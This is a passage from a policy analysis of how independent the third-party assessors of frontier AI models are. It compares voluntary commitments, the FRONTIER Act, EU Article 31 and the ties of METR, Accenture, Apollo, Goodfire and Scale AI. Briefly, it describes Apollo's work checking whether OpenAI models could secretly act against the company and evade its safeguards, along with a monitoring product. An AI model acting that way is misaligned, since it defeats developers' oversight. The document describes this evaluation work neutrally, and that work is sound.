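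Under these dates, the company has to hire the auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that an audit might check. The company could also meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract in December for work that starts in the summer.

The deadlines also don't include a test of independence. Developer B could meet the 31 December deadline for having an external auditor by hiring the data seller from the earlier examples, which earns a third of its income from B. A federal agency buying the same assessment would have to consider the conflict, and an EU authority would probably refuse to admit the firm. Under the accord, the developer chooses its auditor and can replace it without an outside body's approval.

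Some of the critics have a commercial interest in stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the deal, under the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" She runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, and the article discloses that the firm sells the accredited AI assurance services described there. A rule limiting these audits to accredited firms would probably bring Schellman work. But the gap exists regardless of her interest, and anyone can check whether the commitments define independence.

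### Anthropic's terms for embedded evaluators

Anthropic has gone further than the accord's deadlines require. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving this access. The company is also working with Accenture, a large consulting firm, and SecureBio, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

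Anthropic chooses these evaluators itself. Its stated criteria include expertise in testing frontier models and in how such tests can go wrong. For independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Equity is easy to check, but financial dependence is harder to judge without a figure such as the 15% warning level in the international accountants' code.

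The word "operationally" is also unclear. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplies the six METR employees with equipment and workspace, so in an everyday sense the team depends on Anthropic for almost everything it needs to do this job. Anthropic presumably means that METR as an organisation must be able to survive without it. That requirement is sensible, but a law would need to state it. Otherwise, a strict regulator could treat any embedded evaluator as operationally dependent.

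METR takes no money from frontier developers, whereas Anthropic will pay Accenture. Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that the announcement also says pooled or government funding would be better.

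Anthropic's investment of $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year. Even if all of it went to Accenture as fees, which the announcement does not state, it would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture as a whole would easily pass a test of financial dependence, but Faculty, the specialist AI business within it that does the evaluations, might not pass if tested alone. A rule on fee income should therefore specify whether it measures the whole group or the unit that does the assessments. Measuring only the group would miss cases where the firm could survive losing the client but the people writing the report could lose their jobs.

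### Control over what evaluators publish

Anthropic's terms are most specific about publication. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the company as giving up any right to veto METR's assessments. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, privileged communications with lawyers, and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

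This improves on the earlier review in which Anthropic could block publication altogether. The right to criticise redactions discourages Anthropic from removing a passage merely because it is embarrassing. But readers must still rely on METR's account of what is missing, and Anthropic decides first whether something falls into a protected category. An independent person with access to the full text could settle disputes more convincingly than two organisations that need to keep working together.

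A developer can also influence a report without a veto. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay dates from September, before Anthropic published its terms, and its harshest suggestion, that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, goes well beyond its evidence. The point about revocation is stronger, because a promise not to block one report doesn't oblige Anthropic to let METR write another.

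Anthropic and Amodei have compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison holds for where they work and what access they have, but a bank can't remove its examiner. An examiner also works for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish a criticism, but it relies on customers, politicians or Anthropic's own staff to act on it.

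EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, thinks the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as their access. Hugging Face may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so she has an interest in how companies and the public judge such work. Repeatable tests would matter particularly if Anthropic replaced METR, because the new evaluator could check whether METR's results still held.

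### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In November 2026, OpenAI announced arrangements that give its outside assessors a shorter and narrower role. OpenAI chose the assessors itself, and Transluce's pilot covers one subject and lasts six weeks.

A fixed term helps independence in some ways, because the assessors have less time to become friends with the staff and both sides know when the job will end. But if OpenAI dislikes an assessor's findings, it can decline to offer a second contract. The assessor would have more protection under a three-year term that the developer could end only for a reason an outside body accepted.

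### Two assessors in the FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would replace some of these private terms with law. The July text of Representative Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require two separate outside checks. The checks required of a developer would depend on its size over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

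| | Annual compliance audit | Ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
| Main question | Has the developer followed its own published safety framework? | Are the framework, the management and the safeguards good enough? |
| Ties barred | Any financial interest of the developer or the auditor in the other | Ties that compromise independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulations |
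| Who chooses | The developer | The developer, from among licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | The developer may pay, but the fee can't depend on the results | Not specified, though the developer "retains" the IVO |
| Who can remove the assessor | The developer | The developer can hire a different IVO, and the Under Secretary can revoke the licence |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days | The Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months; the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days |

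The rule on the compliance auditor's pay covers the client's fee, which the EU's 2008 template does not.

The ban on financial interests is short and more open to dispute. The contract would be unlawful if either the developer or its auditor owned shares in the other. A consulting contract is less certain to count as a "financial interest", because lawyers often use the phrase for investments and loans. The ban also covers only the auditor and the developer that hires it. A rival developer could own a third of the auditor without breaching the ban, although Article 31 would prevent the equivalent tie in a notified body.

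The audit report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and list any conflicts of the people who took part. This would disclose more ties than the accord does, though the developer publishes the report and may redact it, for example to protect trade secrets or security.

The bill's rules for IVOs are more ambitious. An IVO has to judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels" of protection, which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest experts could easily disagree about that, so a biased assessor would have more room to favour the developer than in an audit of whether the developer kept its own promises. It therefore makes sense to demand more independence from the IVO.

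The July text, however, misplaces its clearest bans, putting the rules on financial interests and fees in the section on the compliance audit and not repeating them for the IVO. The Under Secretary would have to write the IVO's conflict rules within 180 days of enactment. These must cover the IVO's funding sources and require it to check its staff and leaders for ties. The Under Secretary could adopt the same bans, but a later Under Secretary could weaken them without Congress's approval. Neither section stops one firm from doing both jobs for the same developer.

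### IVO licensing as a structural rule

US procurement law examines conflicts one contract at a time, but the bill would apply a structural independence rule to IVOs. An organisation would need a licence before taking its first client. The Under Secretary could grant one only after finding that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry and has an adequate assessment plan. To keep the licence, the organisation would have to remain independent, whatever job it is doing.

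The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan so far that it can't do its job properly.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- A model it verified does not have acceptable protection against catastrophic risk.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
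- It has broken its other duties under the bill.

When a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, an IVO has a defence against losing its licence if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy but the developer failed to act. This gives an IVO a strong reason to write down its doubts. Under this rule, an IVO could lose its licence for a failure like TÜV Rheinland's even if nobody proved that it had a forbidden tie.

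Independence from "the artificial intelligence industry" is a broader requirement than independence from one developer and its competitors. No IVO could meet it if it were read literally, because very large developers would retain the IVO and presumably pay it. The regulations would have to exempt ordinary assessment fees, as the EU effectively does for notified bodies. They would also have to define the industry, which might include chipmakers, cloud companies, investors and software firms that build on frontier models. A big consulting firm with an AI practice would struggle to get a licence if the definition included all of these, but could probably qualify if it covered only frontier developers.

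In addition to the standing licence, the bill requires a senior official at the IVO to sign every assessment report and certify that the IVO is free from conflicts, as the regulations define them. This resembles a bidder's disclosure in US procurement, except that no contracting officer reads it before the work begins. Subcontractors must meet the same conflict rules as the IVO, which avoids the gap that the 2025 procurement proposal would leave for commercial subcontracts.

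An IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate a softer version before the government sees it. The developer must give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and any important limit on that access must appear in the report. When the public version comes out, the federal Attorney General or a participating state's attorney general can ask for a review of excessive redactions, and the Under Secretary must decide within 30 days. METR has no comparable right of appeal under Anthropic's terms.

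The Under Secretary may also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is the bill's closest equivalent to the re-checks in Gujarat, but those were random, so every auditor knew that a check was likely. An official who orders a re-check only after something looks wrong will catch and deter fewer lenient assessors.

### Why a licence may not be enough

The July bill lets the developer choose its IVO and sets no minimum length for the engagement, so a developer unhappy with a critical report could hire a different IVO for the next one. The Under Secretary would already have the critical report, which limits what the developer gains by switching. Over several years, though, IVOs would learn that less critical reports tend to bring repeat business.

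The bill would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The French courts held TÜV liable for carelessness, so PIP's victims would probably have had no claim under such a rule.

There is a reasonable case for some immunity. A nonprofit with 30 employees could not pay for a billion-dollar accident or easily insure against one, so without protection only large firms might apply for a licence. But under the bill developers also choose their IVO, and an immune IVO would face almost no penalty for a lenient assessment except losing its licence. A cap on damages, perhaps at a multiple of the IVO's fee, would preserve some incentive to assess carefully without bankrupting small assessors.

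The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs there are, how independent they are from the industry, and what threatens that independence. These reports could show Congress whether most IVOs depend on the same two or three clients, but they couldn't correct a bad assessment.

### The December proposals and state laws

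Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and, like two other major proposals, would not override stronger state laws.

An important change for assessors concerns state laws. The official *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version says it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning third-party audits or independent verification of catastrophic risk. The summary lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind this provision targeted. Without the provision, a state could add a waiting period or a consulting ban that the federal rules lacked. Assessors might then have to meet several definitions of independence at once, which is easier for a large firm with a legal department than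 for a small nonprofit. But a state could also act if a future Under Secretary wrote weak conflict rules.

Not all existing state rules address assessors' independence. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it sets no conditions on those evaluators' ties to the developer. So readers of a disclosure may not learn whether an evaluator also sold the developer advice.

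The SAFE AI Act, another of the December proposals, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The developer would no longer choose the evaluator or decide whether to keep it, so the change would be much bigger than licensing IVOs. Transformer describes the Act as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

It would also bring in stricter conflict rules that already exist. If the evaluators were federal employees, a criminal statute would bar them from working on a matter that affects their own financial interests. The statute also covers the interests of an organisation with which they are negotiating a job, a situation METR's disclosure form missed. If the government instead hired a contractor to supply them, the procurement rules on organizational conflicts would apply to the firm, and their effect would depend largely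 on the clause the contracting officer wrote. The final text should therefore make clear whether the evaluators are employees or contractors.

### Standards that assessors have written

Voluntary standards fill some of the gaps in these laws and pledges, at least on paper. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. The forum's later open letter covers ownership, other business and pay for embedded evaluators. Neither the accord's deadlines nor the compliance-audit section of the FRONTIER Act includes waiting periods like those Brundage and colleagues propose. Anthropic's criterion on shares appears stricter than their proposal because it rules out equity for evaluators in general, not only for lead auditors.

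A developer can ignore any of these standards today without breaking the law. The FRONTIER Act would give them some legal weight. Its compliance auditors would have to follow "generally accepted" auditing approaches and best practices, and the Under Secretary would have to consider relevant best practices when setting minimum requirements for IVO assessments. Because the field is so new, the accepted practices may be those that existing assessors have agreed among themselves.

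That gives the assessors unusual influence over their own rules. They know better than most officials which kinds of access and which ties matter in practice, but they also have a reason to define independence so that they qualify. An official who adopts one of their standards should check in particular how it treats free access to models, staff friendships with developers, and recent or future jobs there, because the assessors are likely to have those ties themselves. The official would also have to replace vague words with numbers. For example, the open letter rules out other "significant" business with a developer. If that meant anything above 5% of an assessor's income, a firm earning $10 million a year could sell that developer $500,000 of consulting and still count as independent.

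## Applying both sets of rules to actual assessors

Scale AI closely resembles the data seller in the earlier examples. The San Francisco company labels training data for AI developers, and in 2025 it also agreed to test models for the US government. Accenture, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire have other kinds of ties to the developers they assess.

Neither set of rules governs the work these assessors now do for developers. This section therefore applies the US rules as if a federal agency were hiring the assessor to evaluate a frontier model. It applies the EU rules as if a legislator had extended Article 31 to frontier models and kept its wording, except for the ban on "use", which would disqualify any assessor whose staff write code with a frontier model. Failing one of these tests means that an assessor has a tie the rule does not allow, but it is not evidence that the assessor has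 ever softened a finding.

### Scale AI and Meta's purchase

On 10 February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that develops tests for AI models, chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop reported that developers would take part voluntarily and that Scale and the Institute would develop the testing criteria together. Scale argued that governments would have to build costly testing facilities without such an arrangement.

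Four months later Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, according to a Reuters report of 13 June cited in TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*. Contrary Research's *Scale AI* puts Scale's total funding at $15.9 billion, so nearly 90% of it came from Meta, a frontier developer. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, moved to Meta as part of the deal.

The agreement with the Institute may not have been a government purchase. If developers paid Scale for the tests, or nobody did, Subpart 9.5 did not apply. If it was an ordinary contract, the contracting officer had a conflict to address well before Meta invested in Scale. Scale's main business was selling labelled data to companies that build models, so an unfavourable test result might have lost it a customer. The officer could have barred Scale from testing its customers' models or had the Institute's own staff repeat some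 of the tests. Scale's part in writing the criteria could have created another conflict if the Institute had later invited bids for more testing, because Scale's rivals would have had to compete under those criteria.

Meta bought its stake in Scale after the award, the stage at which the US procedure is weakest. The press covered the deal widely, so the lack of a duty to report it would have done little harm. But Subpart 9.5 would not have required the contracting officer to act on the news unless the contract contained a suitable clause. The officer could have stopped the work, since a federal agency can usually end a contract for its own convenience. If the officer had not done so, Scale could have kept testing the models of Meta's competitors until the contract expired, and the officer would have had to consider Meta's stake only before the next award.

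Article 31 would probably have excluded Scale in February 2025, because supplying training data is hard to separate from developing a model. If the authority had read "directly involved" narrowly and admitted Scale, Scale would have had to report Meta's purchase as a relevant change. It could no longer have assessed Meta's models. Nor could it have assessed any other frontier developer's models, because paragraph 4 also requires independence from a provider's competitors, and Meta competes with all of them. The authority would therefore have had to suspend or withdraw Scale's designation.

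The CPSC's rule for laboratories that test children's products would have led to a third result. Meta's 49% stake in Scale is far above the rule's 10% threshold, so Scale would have needed a firewall, but it could have kept testing Meta's models if the regulator had found the firewall adequate.

It is unclear what became of the agreement. The Trump administration renamed the Institute, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes newer agreements that let the government evaluate developers' models before release. These may have reduced the need for Scale, but they don't show that Meta's stake ended the arrangement. At least one other government body was willing to work with Scale after Meta bought its stake, since Scale AI (2025) announced a memorandum with Korea's AI Safety Institute that October on cooperation in evaluation and governance.

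### Accenture

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. Accenture's Faculty business will lead the work, which includes attacking new models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

Accenture is also an important customer of Anthropic's. Stanciuc reports that it has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A report that a Claude model was unsafe could therefore make some of Accenture's services harder to sell.

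A contracting officer would probably not exclude Accenture outright. If an agency had a Claude model evaluated before deciding whether to adopt it, a favourable verdict would lead to a contract to install the model and train the agency's staff, and Accenture would be a natural bidder. The FAR's usual remedy works well here, because the officer could bar Accenture from that second contract. Accenture might then prefer to skip the evaluation and bid for the larger installation contract.

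Its private clients are a harder problem, since a firm of that size won't give up its Claude business for one evaluation. Even with a firewall around Faculty, its managers would still have an interest in the group's sales, so the officer would more likely hire a second evaluator to check the parts that need judgement.

Accenture would have much more trouble with Article 31, even if it never advised Anthropic. ISO/IEC 17065 counts installing or maintaining a certified product as consultancy, and helping a client install Claude is very similar. Accenture might avoid the ban in paragraph 5 by making Faculty a separate legal entity, but paragraph 4 would still apply. Because Accenture uses Claude Code, it would count as a deployer, and so as an operator with an economic interest in the model under assessment. The exception for a body's own use of systems it has assessed might cover Faculty's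 programmers, but it is unlikely to cover the whole group. The authority would have to accept that a subsidiary can be independent of its parent.

Much depends on safeguards that may not exist yet, since Anthropic wrote in September that it was still working out many details of embedded evaluation. An official would want to know whether Faculty's managers receive bonuses tied to Accenture's sales of Claude services, and who outside Faculty can change a report. Anthropic presents the commercial experience as an advantage because Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice. This is a fair point, since someone who has watched a bank install a model may think of failures that laboratory staff would miss.

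### METR

METR avoids developers' money almost entirely. It says it is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. It refuses donations even from employees of frontier developers, but accepts "significant free tokens" from the developers (tokens are the units in which developers measure and charge for use of their models).

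SE Gyges objects that tokens are the developers' main product and that the free tokens METR receives are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the research institute RAND to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to developers' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

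Access is probably the stronger tie. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access, METR could still test the released Claude models as an ordinary customer but would learn much less about the internal ones. Working with several developers makes losing one less damaging. OpenAI also plans two assessments with METR, one of them on its largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

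A contracting officer would have little to worry about in METR's finances. The free tokens would matter if the agency wanted METR to assess a model from a company that supplies them, but the agency could pay for the access needed for that assessment. METR would still receive free tokens for its other research, so the officer might also want some of the tests repeated.

Individuals would need more attention. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman points out that the report's disclosure checklist does not mention the earlier job. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. An officer could set a shorter period in the contract and exclude from the team anyone who worked for the developer within that period or is discussing a job there.

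METR would do better than the other four on Article 31(5), since it doesn't appear to sell advice to developers. It did prototype an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as their models' measured abilities grow, and many developers now have policies based on it. So METR sometimes judges how well a company applies an approach that METR helped to invent. But any developer could adopt the approach, so an authority would probably treat it more like a course open to anyone than like consultancy for one client.

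METR's free tokens are the difficulty under paragraph 4, because Article 31 doesn't say whether free computing counts as a tie. If METR raised $20 million a year in donations and received tokens worth $4 million from a single developer, that developer would supply a sixth of METR's total resources, slightly above the 15% warning level in the accountants' code. Former employment would not be a problem under Article 31, which has no waiting period. However, the three-year rule for medical devices would stop METR's recent recruits from assessing their former employers' models.

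METR might still fail the requirements for staffing and liability insurance, which have nothing to do with independence. Gyges puts METR's workforce at about 35 people, six of whom now work inside Anthropic, a company with thousands of employees.

METR says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest. Its record partly supports this: it publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice in 2026 about the risks of automated research while relying on Anthropic for access. METR also has a good reason to recruit from the same pool as developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote under the user name elizabethbarnes that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. METR therefore has to compete with developers for the people it needs.

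The value of the tokens is the largest unknown. An official would also want to read METR's full conflict-of-interest policy to see how it treats shares those recruits still hold.

### Apollo Research and Goodfire

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price for its evaluations because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the results, which is a stricter rule on results-based pay than Article 31's. It also takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and anyone with a financial interest in one of those organisations cannot work on its evaluation.

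Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the four assessors that OpenAI chose in November, including Apollo, as credible partners and quotes Apollo's terms. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly act against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. They will check, for example, whether training gave models an incentive to act this way and whether any model has tried to during internal use.

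OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

If a federal agency wanted Apollo to evaluate an OpenAI model during those four months, the officer would find a clear case of impaired objectivity, because Apollo would presumably hope for more work from OpenAI. Waiting until the job ended would not remove that hope. A clause barring Apollo from working for OpenAI for a year would weaken it, but Apollo has only a handful of potential clients that large and might turn down the government contract instead. The officer would more likely accept Apollo's tie to OpenAI and have someone else repeat part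 of the evaluation.

Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, which could bias it in the other direction. Companies have more reason to buy a monitor if developers' own safeguards seem weak, and Apollo's assessment at OpenAI includes those safeguards.

Apollo would have an easier time under Article 31, which allows ordinary assessment fees and doesn't limit their share of a body's income. Watcher would again be the main difficulty. If a frontier developer used it as a safeguard, Apollo would be assessing its own product, and an authority could hardly allow that. Sales to hospitals or banks might be acceptable. It is unclear how much Apollo earns from each developer or who buys Watcher.

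Goodfire's job at OpenAI is quite different, although OpenAI calls all four organisations assessors. Its researchers will use their own software to look inside OpenAI's models, aiming to monitor and debug training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

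Under Article 31, debugging a training run would count as direct involvement in development, so Goodfire could not certify any frontier model while it did such work. A US contracting officer would have to keep Goodfire from judging a model it had helped debug, but could still consider it to assess another developer's model. Goodfire's ties to two rival developers would complicate its position under both sets of rules. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. This suggests that it wants to stay separate, but a company bidding for an assessment contract should still disclose such an approach.

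AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake, if Anthropic still has it, but would not prohibit it. Bak-Coleman describes a compromise that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use when writing medical guidelines. A panel member with a tie to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on recommendations the tie affects. Goodfire could similarly supply evidence about the inside of a model made by one of Anthropic's rivals and leave the verdict to another assessor.

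### Diversified firms and specialists

Accenture has so much other business that it hardly depends on any one developer, but a consulting ban would forbid some of that business. Apollo has little outside business to give up, so it probably relies on fees from a few developers. If it sold more copies of Watcher, it would need those fees less but would have another commercial interest to declare. Combining a strict consulting ban with a low limit on fee income might exclude both firms.

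Scale had more than 5,600 employees in October 2025, by Contrary Research's count, but its size did not make it independent of AI developers because they provided much of its business. Goodfire is a specialist but would still break the ban on development work. METR largely avoids both problems because donors fund its work, but it relies on developers for access and free computing.

| Assessor | Financial tie to developers | US contract rules | Article 31 extended to frontier models | Main uncertainty |
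|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Sells data to developers; Meta bought 49% in June 2025 | Conflict from the start; after the purchase, the contract's clauses decide until the next award | Probably refused in February 2025; otherwise loses its designation after the purchase | Who paid for the tests, and what became of the agreement |
| Accenture | Anthropic's payments are a tiny share of revenue, but Accenture sells services built on Claude | Probably eligible with a second evaluator and a bar on installation work | Probably fails | What separates Faculty from the rest of the group |
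| METR | No fees, but free tokens | Probably eligible if the agency pays for access and recent developer staff stay off the team | Probably independent enough, but may lack staff | The value of the tokens, and the treatment of staff shareholdings |
| Apollo Research | Assessment fees from a few developers | Conflict when it assesses a client, manageable with a second evaluator | Probably passes unless a developer uses Watcher | Income from each developer, and who buys Watcher |
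| Goodfire | Works for OpenAI; Anthropic invested in 2025 | Can't judge models it helps to debug; needs safeguards for others | Fails because of its development work | Whether Anthropic still holds its stake |

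## Keeping assessors independent when developers and experts are few

Of the five assessors in the previous section, only METR and Apollo had a reasonable chance of passing Article 31, and METR may be too small. In most industries a regulator could reject the other three and expect competitors to replace them, but frontier AI has few other assessors.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledged in August 2025 that few outside organisations assess frontier models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about the testing of new models, and traced 519 evaluations to the organisations behind them. Developers ran 68% of these themselves. That leaves about 166, or roughly two per system card, and the same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards. A small group of donors, companies and governments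 funds these evaluators, and some of the money comes from the developers they help evaluate. The paper relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss other ties.

Qualified people are as scarce as the organisations. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and their two colleagues (2026), who all work for evaluation organisations themselves, report that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. They warn of an ideological "monoculture" in which assessors and developers share the same ideas about which risks matter. Their account is compatible with what AI companies and safety officials told Curi, which is that the field has always been small and close-knit and that developers' employees are well suited to evaluating models.

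Pay makes recruitment harder. A developer can offer shares in a fast-growing company, which a nonprofit or government agency can't, and an employee who leaves to become an assessor may have to sell their shares in the developer. Tests are also expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp says that a harder hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the test.

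### What a small pool does to each rule

Suppose there are six frontier developers and ten firms that can assess their models. Six of the firms each have a business tie to a different developer, and four have no ties. If a rule excludes a firm only from assessing the developer it has a tie to, each developer still has nine possible assessors. If the rule also requires independence from competitors, as Article 31 does, a firm with a tie to one developer cannot assess any of the six, and only the four untied firms remain. The same rule would exclude far fewer firms if the six companies made unrelated products.

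A contracting officer could in principle consider all ten firms and add safeguards for those with ties, but would have fewer alternatives than usual. If two of the four firms without ties are busy and the other two lack the right skills, the officer would in practice have to choose between a conflicted assessor and no assessment.

### Access that a developer can reduce

A developer that neither pays nor threatens an assessor can still weaken an assessment by limiting time and access. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer caps its use, so they reach the cap before they finish. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". The limits may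 not be deliberate, since computing power is expensive and developers are in a hurry. But an assessor who wants more time next year still has a reason to please the developer.

A consulting ban doesn't end an assessor's dependence on the developer, because an assessor with no income from the developer still needs access to the model. A contract check helps only a little. An agency buying the model can refuse to sign until its tester gets proper access, but most assessments don't involve a government purchase. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who test models without the developer's cooperation may lose access or face legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour", a legal protection for evaluators.

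The obvious remedy is a legal right of access, which the FRONTIER Act would give to licensed assessors of the largest developers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest how such a right could work. Before testing, the assessor would list the evidence it needs in a written plan. The licensing body would check that the requests were proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. They borrow from the EU's Digital Services Act, under which researchers must show that their requests to large online platforms are necessary and proportionate, and a platform may offer other data instead. If a developer never provided the evidence, the assessor could formally find the evidence insufficient, so the developer could not pass by withholding it.

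The main problem with this plan is that arbitration is too slow. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to a count the paper cites, so a six-week arbitration would often end after the launch. A finding of insufficient evidence also has little effect on a developer that is allowed to release the model anyway. The law could forbid release until the arbitrator decides, but developers would then have a strong reason to influence the choice of arbitrator.

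A developer can also technically comply with an access law without helping its auditors. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that access to a million documents is as useless as access to none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. A law can compel interviews, but it can't easily make an engineer volunteer which documents matter.

### Assessors who may want a developer's job

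A legal right of access would not change individual assessors' career prospects. A consulting ban would not have applied to the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company, because the evaluator was not selling it advice. A contracting officer could ask bidders about job talks, but the talks may begin after the contract is awarded.

Waiting periods stop assessors from moving straight to a company they have assessed, but they are much harsher when an industry has few employers. If there are a hundred, a one-year ban on joining a company you have assessed leaves 99 others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered four developers, so the same ban would close all four to anyone who worked on it. Some good candidates would decide not to become assessors.

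That is a reason to phase the rule in. A legislator could begin with measures that cost almost nothing, such as a duty to report job talks with a developer immediately and stop working on that developer's assessment. A three-month wait could follow, then a full year once more people have trained for the work. A public fund could pay people while they wait. If 20 evaluators a year left for developers and each cost $300,000 a year, the fund would need $1.5 million for a three-month wait and $6 million for a full year.

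The waiting period has to be in a statute because California, where METR is based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining another company. The statute should also set the dates of each phase. Without fixed dates, developers and assessors could say every year that the pool was still too small. Even a full year would not remove the incentive for someone willing to wait.

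### Reports about the federal testing centre

Both approaches depend on an authority that must itself be independent. In the US, the most relevant authority is a small Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which chose Scale AI as an evaluator, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A June 2026 discussion draft in Congress proposed that it license independent verification organizations.

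On 8 November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

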